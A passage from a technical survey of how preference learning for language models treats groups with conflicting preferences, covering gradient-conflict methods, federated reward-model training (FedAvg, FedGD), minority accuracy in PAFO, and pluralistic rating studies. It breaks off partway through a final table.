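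That works only because the groups agree about clarity. If religion were the only feature, the steps would be (0, −4) and (0, 1), and PCGrad would reduce both to zero. It would avoid harming either group by leaving the model's scores for religious replies as they were before training, and those scores may already favor one group.

*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) notes that PCGrad's convergence guarantee covers only two tasks with convex losses. Under the guarantee, training reaches a point where no small step would improve both tasks. When two groups give opposite labels to a single pair of replies, every possible gap between the replies' scores is such a point, so the guarantee doesn't determine which gap the model reaches.

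*Beyond Compromise* (2026) argues that training stalls when updates must strictly avoid conflict between preferences. Its method lets an update temporarily worsen performance on one preference if it brings large gains to a "dominant coalition" of the others. These preferences are separate objectives for the model's replies. If they were groups of people, the same minority could be outside the coalition at every step, and the result might be much like ordinary pooling.

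### Conflict without disagreement

Most evidence on gradient conflict in language models comes from training on several languages. In *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution*, Hoang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on 1,630 examples translated into eight languages, including English and Swahili. They counted a conflict in a layer whenever the gradients for at least two languages had a negative inner product. Conflicts clustered in certain layers, often the earliest or the last. Llama-3-8B, which started out weaker in languages other than English, had severe conflicts throughout training, while Qwen3-8B had only occasional ones.

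They therefore applied PCGrad and two similar methods separately to each block of the model's weights. The table gives average scores on reading, science, mathematics and general knowledge in the eight languages.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Equal data from each language | PCGrad by block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 38.8 | 44.0 | 45.3 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.5 | 44.7 | 46.1 | 46.9 |
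| Qwen3-4B | 63.4 | 62.0 | 62.2 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.4 | 67.6 | 68.1 | 69.2 |

PCGrad beat balanced training by about one or two points on every model. On the two Qwen models, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the average from its starting value, while PCGrad raised it slightly.

In the researchers' comparison, applying PCGrad to the whole model at once gave 63.6 on Qwen3-4B and 69.3 on Qwen3-8B, almost the same as applying it by block. This is evidence against the idea that the gains come from resolving conflicts where they occur. Working by block mainly saved memory, about 29%. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) found a similarly small difference when training a Qwen model on several kinds of task. Projecting each module's gradient separately gave an average score of 44.9, compared with 44.2 for projecting the whole gradient.

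The eight languages' training examples were translations of one another, so the right answers were the same in every language, but the gradients still conflicted. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) found a similar conflict within a single language. When a model trained on several paraphrases of the same instruction, for 57% of the trainable weights at least two paraphrases pushed in opposite directions. These weights were mostly in early layers. Averaging the gradients canceled about a fifth of their size, but the inner products between the paraphrases' full gradients stayed positive. Opposite signs on individual weights are therefore common even without any disagreement, so a developer can't use them to find groups with opposed values.

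### Well-tuned ordinary training

Two large studies cast doubt on whether methods like PCGrad help at all. In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) trained models to translate English into French and Chinese. Under ordinary training, they varied the share of French examples from 10% to 90%, which traced a curve of the best available trade-offs between the two languages. When they trained with PCGrad and four other specialized methods, every result fell on the same curve. In most runs, the weights these methods gave each language hardly changed.

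In this comparison, testing only three learning rates, as researchers often do, introduced six to seven times as much variation as repeating a run with different random seeds. A new method can therefore seem better because its developers tuned it more carefully than the baseline. Rankings also depended on how much each language counted in the final score. One specialized method beat PCGrad when French counted for 90% of the score but lost to it when the languages counted equally. Some apparent improvements in optimization therefore come from changing how much weight each language's loss gets.

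Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) similarly found, in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, that adding up the tasks' losses, with standard regularization to prevent overfitting, matched or beat the specialized methods in both supervised and reinforcement learning. They suggest that many of these methods work partly by acting as regularization.

Theory gives some reason to expect this. When every loss is convex, each point on the trade-off curve results from ordinary training with some fixed set of weights, so no method can beat well-chosen weights. Neural networks' losses aren't convex, and *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) identifies a failure of summed losses, which it calls "gradient disagreement". Specialized methods could still have an advantage in such cases. Hoang and colleagues' gains are some evidence of this, but they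 compared their method only with ordinary and balanced training and, unlike Xin and colleagues, didn't search over fixed weights for the languages.

When groups have opposed preferences, any move along the curve favors one group over another, and no optimizer can avoid that choice. Xin and colleagues found one reliable way to improve both languages, which was to use the extra computation for a larger model. Larger models help when tasks compete for the network's capacity, but they can't make one score gap agree with two opposite labels.

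### Interference between languages

Languages with little data don't always gain the most from sharing, although the ratings example suggests that groups with little data should. *Interference Matrix* (2025) measured how pairs of 83 languages affected one another in a model that reads text, and found that languages with little data were more vulnerable to interference and more likely to harm the languages trained alongside them. *ATLAS* (2025) measured transfer between 38 languages and found that some, such as Urdu and Pashto, did worse when trained with any of the other languages considered.

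In the ratings example, sharing data hurt a group only because the groups' averages differed. In a network of limited size, languages also have to share the model's weights, and a language with little data can end up with too few of them even if nothing in the other languages contradicts it. A small cultural group that writes in its own language could therefore be hurt both by other groups' different preferences and by other languages taking up most of the model.

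In both studies, the effect also depended on which languages were trained together. *ATLAS* found that a shared script and a shared language family each improved transfer. *Interference Matrix* found that script predicted interference better than family did, and that one language could interfere with another without the reverse being true. An obvious similarity, such as a shared language family, is therefore an unreliable guide to which groups will help each other.

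### How often individual clients lose

In *Graph-Based Dynamic Expert Selection for Personalized Federated Learning*, Mueller and Street (2026) counted how many clients were harmed by training with others, meaning that they scored more than half a point lower than with a model they had trained alone.

Their simplest way of sharing was a global ensemble, in which every client trains its own model and all the models vote on each case with equal weight. They compared it with several personalized methods. In one, FML, each client's model and a small shared model learn from each other's predictions. In their own method, FedDES, each client learns which other clients' models to rely on for each case.

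One experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten categories, divided among 20 clients so that each had a different mix. Another used DomainNet, where clients had the same ten categories in different styles, such as sketches and paintings. A third used eICU, where the clients were 50 hospitals and the task was to predict which intensive-care patients would die.

| Data | Average score alone | Average score of ensemble | Harmed by ensemble | Harmed by FML | Harmed by FedDES |
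|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, very different mixes | 87.3 | 41.4 | 98% | 15% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, different mixes | 72.8 | 53.8 | 95% | 8% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, more similar mixes | 68.5 | 57.0 | 87% | 12% | 0% |
| DomainNet | 46.2 | 55.1 | 14% | 19% | 0% |
| eICU | 66.2 | 66.7 | 53% | 32% | 15% |

On CIFAR-10, the ensemble did worse than local training for 87% to 98% of clients. Many of the models had been trained on few or no examples of the categories a given client needed, and they confidently voted for the wrong ones. On DomainNet, where every model had been trained on every category, the same equal vote raised the average by nine points and harmed only 14% of clients. The results differed because of how the data varied between clients. These rates apply only to voting. A single model trained on all clients' photographs would have been trained on all ten CIFAR-10 categories.

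The hospital results are the most useful warning because the differences between hospitals arose naturally. The ensemble raised the average score by half a point but made more than half of the hospitals worse off. FML raised the average by almost two points and still made about a third of them worse off.

A gain for one client can hide losses in the same way. Mueller and Street split each client's gain into the cases that sharing corrected and those it made wrong. On DomainNet, FML corrected 12.6% of cases and made 8.6% wrong, for an average gain of four points. The same split on preference data would show a developer whether a religious group was gaining correct predictions about clarity while losing them about faith.

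*Structural Negative Transfer in Federated Graph Neural Networks* describes a more extreme case. Among clients that held citation networks and similar data, one with an unusual network lost more than half of its achievable accuracy by joining the group. The average across clients hid this loss. The best of five remedies aimed at unusual clients beat a tuned baseline, but it did no better than an equally strong correction that ignored how unusual each client was. Like Xin and colleagues' results, this is a reason to doubt small gains from methods designed for minorities until researchers have compared those methods with a simple alternative of the same strength.

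### From images and languages to opposed values

The trade-off between noise and bias also applies to preferences, because it follows from averaging, whatever people are judging. But the measured rates of harm don't carry over, because they come from tasks where one good enough model could serve everybody. In image classification, a photograph of a cat has the same correct label for every client, and in translation, the instructions specify whether to write French or Chinese. That isn't the case when groups give opposite labels to the same replies. Putting the group's name in the prompt makes the task more like translation, but how well this works has to be tested on opposed preference labels.

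Heterogeneity is also a single number for the whole model, but a group may agree with others on some questions and disagree on others. Suppose a group has 20 ratings about clarity, where it matches everyone else, and 20 about faith, where it differs from the pooled average by 0.5. With pooled noise of 0.001, the average error is 0.126 if both sets are pooled, 0.05 if neither is, and 0.026 if only the clarity ratings are. A developer may therefore do better by choosing which of a group's judgments to pool than by pooling all or none of them.

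The most important difference is that the theorem and the ratings example penalize the size of a mistake, while fine-tuning with a weak KL penalty depends mostly on which reply scores higher. Suppose the group with 20 ratings slightly prefers the faith-affirming message, with a true average of +0.1, and the pooled average is −0.1. The table shows how often each method would pick the wrong message if the estimates follow bell curves.

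| Method | Squared error | Chance of favoring the wrong message |
|---|---|---|
| The group's own 20 ratings | 0.050 | 33% |
| Pooled average | 0.041 | 99.9% |
| Best mixture | 0.023 | 54% |

Pooling reduces the group's squared error but makes the model almost certain to favor the message the group likes less. The mixture that has less than half the error of the group's own ratings also favors the wrong message more often than not. Both methods count as successful transfer under the standard definition. But if the developer then fine-tunes a language model on these scores with a weak enough penalty, the group would usually be better off if the developer had used only its own noisy ratings.

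## Whether a model trained on conflicting groups can still be adapted to each

In the previous section's last example, pooling hurt the group because the developer used the shared scores unchanged. A group can instead train the shared model further on its own comparisons. A model that predicts the group's choices badly may still be a good starting point if a little training corrects it. Kim and colleagues tested this on groups that give opposite labels, and used the results to develop a method called FedGD (federated learning with group debiasing).

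### Three starting points

Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write two replies to each of 52,000 prompts. For half of the prompts, the replies differed in level (elementary or PhD), and for the rest they differed in tone (humorous or serious). Forty simulated clients, in four groups of ten, chose between the replies. Each group preferred a different combination of level and tone, such as elementary and humorous. Each client had 1,200 comparisons for training and 50 for testing.

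The researchers trained a starting reward model in three ways. Pooled central training mixed everyone's comparisons in each batch. Per-group training produced a separate central model for each true group, which requires knowing the groups in advance. In each round of FedAvg, five clients each trained for 30 steps on their own comparisons, and the server then averaged the results. After this initial training, every client fine-tuned its own copy of the starting model.

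| Starting model | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy after ten local steps | Wrong predictions corrected in ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled central | 50.5% | 52.2% | 21% |
| One per true group | 92.2% | 91.5% | 26% |
| FedAvg | 50.4% | 93.5% | 92% |

Half of the clients want the elementary reply and half want the PhD-level one, so any single model agrees with about half of them. A model can therefore start near 50% accuracy overall even if it has learned something and favors some groups over others. The FedAvg model started at about 80% for the PhD–humorous group and about 20% for the elementary–serious group, whose tastes are exactly opposite. Ten adaptation steps brought every group above 90%.

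FedAvg's two-point lead over the per-group models is less impressive than its recovery from 50%. The per-group models were trained without useful data from other groups, since the elementary–humorous clients prefer the same reading level as the elementary–serious ones. When Kim and colleagues trained for 400 rounds instead of 200, the two methods were nearly level after ten local steps, at 92.5% and 92.2%, but FedAvg led by three points after 80 steps.

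### Why averaging can help

Kim and colleagues base their explanation on the same idea as FedRep, that groups with opposite preferences can share the features that distinguish replies. They argue that averaging reinforces those features, while the groups' opposite preferences cancel out. The resulting model can tell the replies apart but doesn't strongly favor either side.

As an invented example of how this can happen, suppose a reward model scores replies by $h\,(b_1x_1 + b_2x_2)$, where $x_1$ is how religious a reply is and $x_2$ is how long it is. The two properties vary independently and by the same amount. The weights $b$ start at (0.6, 0.8), and the multiplier $h$ starts at zero. A religious group's true score is $+x_1$ and a secular group's is $-x_1$, so neither cares about length. Training on each group reduces its squared error with a step size of 0.5.

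After one step, the multiplier $h$ is +0.3 for the religious group and −0.3 for the secular group, and the weights $b$ haven't changed. If the server averages now, $h$ returns to zero and the round changes nothing. If each group takes a second step before averaging, $h$ reaches +0.45 and −0.45, and both groups change $b$ to (0.72, 0.76). They change $b$ in the same way because the change depends on the product of $h$ and the sign of the group's preference, which is positive for both. Averaging then returns $h$ to zero but keeps the improved $b$, which puts more weight on religion and less on length.

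In *FedAvg with Fine Tuning*, Collins, Hassani and colleagues (2022) studied linear regression with clients whose true models combine the same few features in different ways. They proved that FedAvg recovers those features if each client takes at least two local steps, and that it does so faster when the clients are more diverse. With one local step, FedAvg can fail, staying at least 70% as far from the true features as it started. The proof assumes that clients have unlimited data and that their preferences differ along every shared feature.

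In their simulation, the one-step version settled at a point where no small change would improve the pooled loss, but ordinary FedAvg didn't. FedAvg's model still had the lower error after a new client fine-tuned it, so a model that fits the pooled data well isn't necessarily easy to adapt. The 2021 theorem on pooling versus training alone doesn't cover this benefit because it assumes a strongly convex loss, which excludes models that learn their own features.

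Local training mattered in the reward-model experiments, as it does in the theory. Kim and colleagues had clients train for 1 to 30 steps before averaging, and FedAvg's advantage over pooled training grew with the number of steps. The advantage largely disappeared when they cut the learning rate by a factor of ten, which left clients too little time to adapt before the server averaged their models.

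### Flatness and distance

To explain why the FedAvg model adapts so quickly, Kim and colleagues measured how much its gradient changes after one training step. For $n$ weights with gradients $g_i$ before the step and $g_i'$ after it, the gradient quotient is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\frac{g_i'}{g_i}-1\right|$$

A value of zero means the next step goes in the same direction as the last, so small steps add up. A value of 1 means the gradients change, on average, by as much as their own size, and later steps may undo earlier ones. The quotient was 0.10 for FedAvg, 0.86 for the per-group models and 1.14 for the pooled model. Kim and colleagues describe the low value as flatness.

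They attribute the flatness to small score gaps. On held-out comparisons, the FedAvg model's gaps averaged about 2.4 points in either direction, compared with about 16 for the pooled model. Small gaps help because a client who disagrees has less to reverse, but they don't make the loss flat by themselves. The Bradley–Terry loss curves most sharply at a gap of zero and is almost straight where the model is badly wrong. The flatness must therefore come partly from how the network's scores respond to its weights, which the experiments don't explain.

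The pooled model's large gaps are also surprising, because the best fit to an even split is a gap of zero. This model was almost certain of its choices and wrong half the time, probably because it memorized its training data. Forty clients with 650 prompts each account for all 26,000 prompts on each style question, so the pooled data probably never contained the same pair with both labels. Based on the settings in Kim's dissertation, which contains an earlier version of the study, pooled training covered each comparison about ten times. The pooled model might have been a stronger competitor if training had stopped earlier.

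### When the groups are unequal

Kim and colleagues then changed the group sizes, putting 15 clients in each of the two groups that preferred elementary replies and 5 in each of the two that preferred PhD-level ones. Humor still divided the clients 20–20. After 200 rounds, the FedAvg model's accuracy was 61.8% before any local steps and at the same level after ten. Before local steps, it was 98% for the elementary–humorous group but only about 10% for the PhD–serious group. After 80 steps, accuracy for the other three groups was still lower than for the elementary–humorous group.

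The invented example shows how this imbalance can arise. If three quarters of the clients are religious, the average multiplier after the first round is +0.225 instead of zero. The weights $b$ improve as much as before, but the next round starts biased toward the majority. In the experiment, the average gap on wrong predictions grew from 2.3 to 27 points. A single step on the small groups' data still moved 97% of the wrong predictions in the right direction, but the gap was so large that ten steps corrected only 2% of them.

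Random sampling made the imbalance worse in many rounds. When five clients are drawn from a population of 40, of whom 30 prefer elementary replies, at least four of the five prefer them in 63% of rounds, and all five do in 22%.

Uneven group sizes don't explain the whole result. The model must have strongly favored humorous replies to start at 98% for the elementary–humorous group, even though the clients were evenly split on humor. The elementary–serious group also adapted slowly, although it was one of the two large groups. Chance may be responsible, since the five clients in a round can never split evenly. When the population is split 20–20, about a third of rounds have a 4–1 or 5–0 split.

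The split on each question seems to matter more than group size. Kim's dissertation tested groups of 5, 15, 15 and 5, in the same order, so both questions split 20–20. With these groups, a single FedAvg model still gave the highest accuracy after local training.

The harm also depended on when training stopped. After 400 rounds with the 15/15/5/5 split, FedAvg reached 90.6% accuracy in ten local steps, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points across clients. This implies that the ten clients in the small groups averaged at least about 81%. Kim and colleagues conclude that imbalance "slows rather than prevents" the training of an adaptable model.

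### Balancing who takes part

If the developer knows the groups, a simple remedy is to sample one client from each group in every round, plus one more at random, so that both style questions always split 3–2. With this change, FedAvg reached 92.4% after 200 rounds and ten local steps, and every group passed 90%.

FedGD does the same without knowing the groups:

1. The server keeps several temporary reward models and uses them to sort the clients into clusters, much as IFCA does, every 20 rounds.
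2. Halfway through training, the server fixes the groups and discards the temporary models.
3. The server trains a new reward model on all the clients. It samples the groups equally and gives each group in a round equal weight when averaging.
4. Each client fine-tunes its own copy.

Unlike IFCA, FedGD uses the clusters only to decide which clients take part, so they needn't match the true groups exactly. With four clusters, FedGD found all four groups. With two, it merged them by reading level and still reached 91.0%, because the clients were unevenly split only on reading level and balancing that was enough.

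With the same total of 400 rounds, FedGD was about two points ahead of FedAvg in the unequal setting after ten local steps, but the two were level after 80. FedGD therefore helps the model adapt faster, which matters if clients have little computing power.

### Thirty-four real annotators

Kim and colleagues also used 144,502 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, treating each of 34 annotators as a client. The table gives average accuracy after 240 local steps.

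| Model | No shared training | Pooled central | FedAvg | FedGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B | 54.6% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61.1% | 64.5% | 68.5% | 70.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 67.7% | 66.4% | 71.5% | 72.4% |

Sharing through FedAvg improved every model by four to eight points. Balancing the sample added another one or two points. On the smallest model, FedGD led FedAvg by 24 of 1,700 test comparisons in a single run. That lead could be chance, although FedGD also led on the other two models.

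Adaptation itself improved accuracy much less than in the simulation. It raised FedGD's accuracy on the smallest model from 60.6% to 64.4%, but FedAvg's accuracy on Gemma by only 0.2 points. This may be because the annotators mostly agree about summaries, or because much of their disagreement comes from carelessness, which a model can't learn to predict through local training. Nobody knows which preference groups these annotators belong to, so the average accuracies don't show whether adaptation helped a minority.

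### Grouping compatible clients first

The simulated clients had 1,200 comparisons each, far more than a small group might supply. Yang, Yuan and Yang (2026), in *Collaborative Personalized Preference Alignment for LLMs under Data Deficiency*, gave each client only 20 examples for adaptation. Their method, Approximate Pareto Optimality (APO), trains an "aligner" that rewrites a language model's answers to suit a client. Each client weights a set of shared objectives, such as 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety.

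APO sorts clients into clusters before they share any training. Each client multiplies its loss on each objective by the weight it gives that objective, then ranks the results. If both losses are 0.5, a client that weights helpfulness at 0.9 and safety at 0.1 has weighted losses of 0.45 and 0.05, so it ranks helpfulness first. A client with the opposite weights ranks safety first and goes into a different cluster. APO then subdivides the clusters by how each client would need to shift the balance among objectives.

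Each cluster trains a shared starting model in two phases. In the first, clients combine their objectives' gradients so that a step doesn't worsen the objective with the highest weighted loss, though it may temporarily worsen others. In the second, clients adapt the model in three steps on a few examples, and the server moves the starting model toward the adapted models.

In a preliminary test with 15 clients, 20 examples each and Llama-3.2-3B, a shared starting point raised a measure called hypervolume from 0.728 to 0.820. Hypervolume scales each objective's score to between 0 and 1 and gives the share of all possible score combinations that the results match or beat. With two objectives, a result of (0.8, 0.5) covers 40% of the combinations, and adding a result of (0.5, 0.8) raises this to 55%. A wider range of good trade-offs raises hypervolume, but the measure doesn't show how good the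 results were at any one client's preferred trade-off.

### Do the studies disagree about clusters?

The rise to 0.820 was measured against clients who trained alone from a random start, so it isn't evidence for clustering. In Yang and colleagues' larger experiments, APO's clusters raised the average score to 0.72, from 0.70 with clusters based only on clients' stated weights. On Llama, APO also scored higher than a FedAvg version that skipped the practice phase, with 0.83 against 0.76 on one dataset and 0.79 against 0.74 on another. Neither comparison included a version of APO without clusters.

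Kim and colleagues' evidence against clusters is also weaker than it looks. Starting from FedBiscuit's cluster models, clients reached only 66.9% after ten steps with equal groups. But in this setup, FedBiscuit's averaging rule moves each cluster's model only about 3% of the way toward its clients' models in a typical round, while FedAvg replaces the whole model. The models trained on the true groups are a fairer test of separation, and they reached about 92%.

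The two studies also involve different kinds of conflict. APO's theory assumes that clients in a cluster share the same objectives and differ only in how much weight they give each one, so none prefers a dishonest answer to an honest one. In the FedGD experiments, groups wanted opposite replies, and their preferences canceled when the split was even. Updates from clients that weight the objectives differently may conflict only partly and not fully cancel, which would make separating those clients more useful.

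APO's clients also take only two local steps before averaging, compared with 30 in the FedGD experiments. Kim and colleagues found little benefit from averaging when clients trained so briefly. The studies are therefore compatible, and running APO with and without clusters at different numbers of local steps would test this directly.

### Style, values and users who never adapt

Most of the FedGD results come from a model with half a billion parameters, and the largest model tested had about two billion. The reward model takes two replies as input and predicts which one a client will choose. Kim and colleagues didn't train a language model on those predictions, so the results don't show whether each group would get better replies.

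The simulated disagreements were also about style. GPT-4o-mini wrote each pair to differ on one clear feature that every group could use. A disagreement about faith may be similar if both groups respond to how religious a reply is. But when a feature matters to only one group, such as denomination, the other groups' data don't help the model learn it, and no opposite preference cancels out that group's preference. APO's results have a related limit, because the rewritten answers were scored by a reward model rather than by the people they were meant to suit.

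A group benefits only if someone adapts the model to it. Without adaptation, even equal-sized groups can be badly served. About four times in five, the FedAvg model initially chose the reply that the elementary–serious group disliked. Balancing the sample doesn't solve this. In the unequal setting, it lowered average accuracy before adaptation from 61.8% to 55.0%, because the model favored the large groups less. The average was still above 50%, which means that the model still leaned toward elementary replies. A developer who balances the training but skips the adaptation therefore gives the larger groups a worse model, and the PhD groups still don't get one that matches their preferences.

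## How far minority groups still lag in measured accuracy

*PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a reward model given information about each user could serve minorities as well as everyone else without special treatment. On simulated users, two of the three personalized methods did either worse or only barely better for minorities than training that ignored the user.

### Preference support

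Zhao and colleagues define a minority by how few other people share its preferences. They call this quantity support. To calculate a user's support, take each pair of replies the user has compared and count how many other users would pick the same reply:

$$\mathrm{Supp}(u) = \frac{1}{N_u\,(M-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{N_u}\ \sum_{v\neq u} A_v^{(u,i)}$$

Here $N_u$ is the number of pairs, $M$ is the number of users, and $A_v^{(u,i)}$ is 1 if user $v$ agrees with user $u$ on pair $i$ and 0 otherwise. With 20 pairs and 99 other users, there are 1,980 chances to agree. If the others agree 1,188 times, the user's support is 60%.

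Support doesn't depend on demographics or on how much data a user supplies. Every simulated user supplied 20 training comparisons, so a preference was rare only because few users held it.

The first dataset, Personal-LLM, had 100 simulated users. Ten existing reward models scored eight replies to each prompt, and a set of weights on those scores defined each user's preferences. The researchers drew the weights so that one reward model usually got nearly all of a user's weight, which made users differ sharply. The 15 users with the lowest support formed the minority.

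The second dataset, DSP, had 500 simulated users, who each always preferred replies in one style to replies in any other. The preferred style was academic for 60% of users, business for 25%, and entertaining, literary or plain for 5% each. The last three groups together formed the minority. Support was the share of users who preferred the same style.

### Accuracy for minorities and majorities

The table gives the share of choices that each reward model predicted correctly. Ordinary training ignores who the user is. Group Preference Optimization (GPO) trains a small network to predict preferences from a few examples. P-RLHF is the user-embedding method from *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, and the methods in the last three rows build on it.

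| Method | Personal-LLM: minority | Personal-LLM: majority | DSP: minority | DSP: majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| Variational preference learning | 50.3% | 86.7% | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| GPO | 34.0% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| P-RLHF | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| P-RLHF with a fairness penalty | 71.3% | 90.1% | 69.1% | 79.0% |
| P-RLHF with reweighting | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
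| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

GPO widened the gap between majority and minority accuracy on Personal-LLM from 31 points to 55. It got two thirds of the minority's choices wrong, which is worse than random guessing. Its majority accuracy was slightly higher than under ordinary training, so a developer who looked only at the majority would have seen an improvement.

P-RLHF did much better, especially on DSP, where it raised minority accuracy by 38 points. PAFO raised it by 43 points over ordinary training, so most of that gain comes from the user embedding and the user's past choices. The steps specific to PAFO added about five points for the minority on each dataset.

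The low DSP scores under ordinary training are what we would expect if the model ranked styles by popularity. Such a model puts academic replies first and business replies second. A literary user's preferred reply loses to both, and on average a minority style beats one of the other two minority styles. Accuracy would then be 25% for the minorities and about 93% for the majority. The trained model scored higher than this for the minorities and lower for the majority, probably because it saw the data only once.

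### A specialist for each group, then one model

PAFO starts by training a personalized model on everyone's comparisons. This model mostly learns the majority's preferences, so it serves as the majority's specialist. PAFO then trains copies of it further on minority data to produce minority specialists.

The last step, distillation, trains a single "student" model to imitate the specialists. The student starts as a copy of a minority specialist. For each training comparison, the specialist for that user's group calculates the gap between the two replies' scores. If the gap is 2, the specialist gives the preferred reply an 88% chance of winning. A student whose gap is −1 gives it only 27%, so training raises the student's gap. The total loss also includes the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss on the user's actual choice:

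$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{choices}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{specialists}}$$

After training, the student no longer needs group labels, but it still needs the user's embedding and some of the user's past choices. The researchers tested it on new comparisons from users in its training data, so the results don't show how it would perform for users outside that data.

In one example, a user with literary tastes asks for three things needed for a successful job hunt. One reply is in rhyming verse and the other is a numbered list. P-RLHF gave the verse a 2% chance of being the user's choice, while PAFO gave it 66%.

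### Does the majority pay for it?

Zhao and colleagues say that PAFO achieves a Pareto improvement, meaning that it helps at least one group without making any other worse off. On DSP, its majority accuracy was 78.72%, compared with 78.76% for ordinary training. The difference is about three comparisons out of 8,500, which is no real evidence of harm. PAFO was slightly better for the majority than P-RLHF on both datasets, and P-RLHF is a fairer baseline than ordinary training because it also has information about the user.

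The result is not very surprising, because the groups' labels no longer conflict once a model's predictions account for the style each user likes. A model that recognized all five styles could predict nearly every choice, so an accuracy of 79% left plenty of room for every group to improve. The majority figure also averages academic and business users, so a loss for the smaller of those groups could go unnoticed.

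PAFO's training steps also provably point in roughly the same direction as a step that would help every group, if each specialist gives the user's preferred reply at least as high a probability as the student does. The bound in the proof is useful only if a leftover covariance term is small. Neither condition is certain to hold, so the case for improvement without tradeoffs rests on the experiments.

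Simple reweighting was nearly as accurate as PAFO for the minority. On Personal-LLM, PAFO predicted five more of the minority's 300 test comparisons correctly. On DSP, it predicted 26 more of 1,500 correctly, but the accuracy gap between minority and majority was slightly smaller under reweighting. PAFO's advantage on DSP was clearer for the majority, where it predicted about 200 more of 8,500 choices correctly.

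The reweighting was also mild. The researchers multiplied the loss on minority comparisons by 1.1, 1.2 or 1.3. Even at 1.3, a minority with 15% of the data has only 19% of the total weight, and equal weight would require a factor of about 5.7. Heavier weights might have helped the minority more, though they would probably have lowered the majority's accuracy further, but the researchers didn't test them.

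PAFO also loses most of what its specialists learn. Used alone, a minority specialist predicted 86.7% of the minority's choices on Personal-LLM and 82.7% on DSP, compared with 75.0% and 74.5% for the student. It predicted only 74.5% and 49.4% of the majority's choices, but a developer who knows each user's group could use the minority specialist for minorities and P-RLHF for everyone else. This would shrink the gap between the groups to under three points on Personal-LLM and put the minority ahead on DSP.

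### Real people in learned clusters

Results from real people suggest a much smaller gap. In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model that takes three of a person's past choices, generates a description of their likely preferences, and scores new replies against that description. They tested it on conversations from 720 participants in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies.

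To check whether the model neglected minorities, the researchers sorted the comparisons into 50 clusters of similar preferences. The clusters held between 18 and 930 comparisons, with a median of 105. Accuracy was 65.3% when every comparison counted equally and 65.2% when every cluster counted equally. If the model had been systematically less accurate on small clusters, the second figure would have been noticeably lower.

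Accuracy in individual clusters ranged from 58% to 75%, but this spread could be due to chance. In a cluster with 105 comparisons, the measured accuracy has a standard error of nearly five points, and the standard deviation across clusters was only four points. By contrast, an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model with 70 billion parameters scored 63.4% over all comparisons but 60.6% when clusters counted equally, which suggests that pooled training left it less accurate on the smaller clusters.

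Learned clusters can hide gaps in accuracy between groups. Zhang, Lin and colleagues formed clusters from the model's descriptions of people's preferences, then adjusted them using people's choices. If the model wrongly describes a religious user's preferences as typical, that user may be placed in a large, typical cluster. Suppose such a cluster has 160 comparisons from secular users, which the model predicts with 70% accuracy, and 40 from religious users, which it predicts with 45% accuracy. If the model's accuracy for everyone outside the cluster is 65%, comparing clusters won't reveal the lower accuracy for religious users, because this cluster's overall accuracy is also 65%.

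In another of their experiments, the model's accuracy on PRISM fell to 57.7% when it judged replies using only the preferences of eight similar users, which shows how much people within a cluster differ. A small cluster also needn't contain a minority in Zhao and colleagues' sense, because it might reflect an unusual topic on which most people would agree.

A stronger test would group people by something other than the model's own guesses. PRISM records participants' religion, age and location, so researchers could compare accuracy across those labels. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) suggest combining the two approaches by looking for clusters in which the error rates of two known groups differ most.

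Gaps between real groups may also look smaller because real people's choices are hard to predict. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of chatbot replies again after three days and preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. If each choice independently matches a person's lasting preference 80% of the time, two choices will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Even a perfect model of lasting preferences would then predict only 80% of choices. The sample is small and the replies weren't from PRISM, but if accuracy can't go much above 80%, a group whose lasting preferences are modeled perfectly could lead a group whose choices are guessed at random by only 30 percentage points, compared with 50 for simulated users whose choices are always consistent.

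### Changing whose ratings count

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (AAAI 2026), Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked whether a group's ratings change a model's behavior at all. They recruited 1,095 people, nearly all living in the United States or Germany. Each person read five replies to prompts about gender and rated each reply on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, which produced 27,375 ratings.

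The groups judged the same replies differently. Men had 18% lower odds than women of rating a reply higher for toxicity. Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants of rating a reply higher for emotional awareness, and conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals. People within each group also disagreed a lot. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, agreement about toxicity ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants.

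The researchers then fine-tuned seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on different groups' ratings, using equal numbers of ratings from the groups they compared. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' replies for emotional awareness and toxicity, each from 0 to 1. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher on the same measure than those trained on Black participants' ratings. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's ratings.

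Technical choices often mattered more than whose ratings the developer used:

| Choice | Difference in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | 0.035 |
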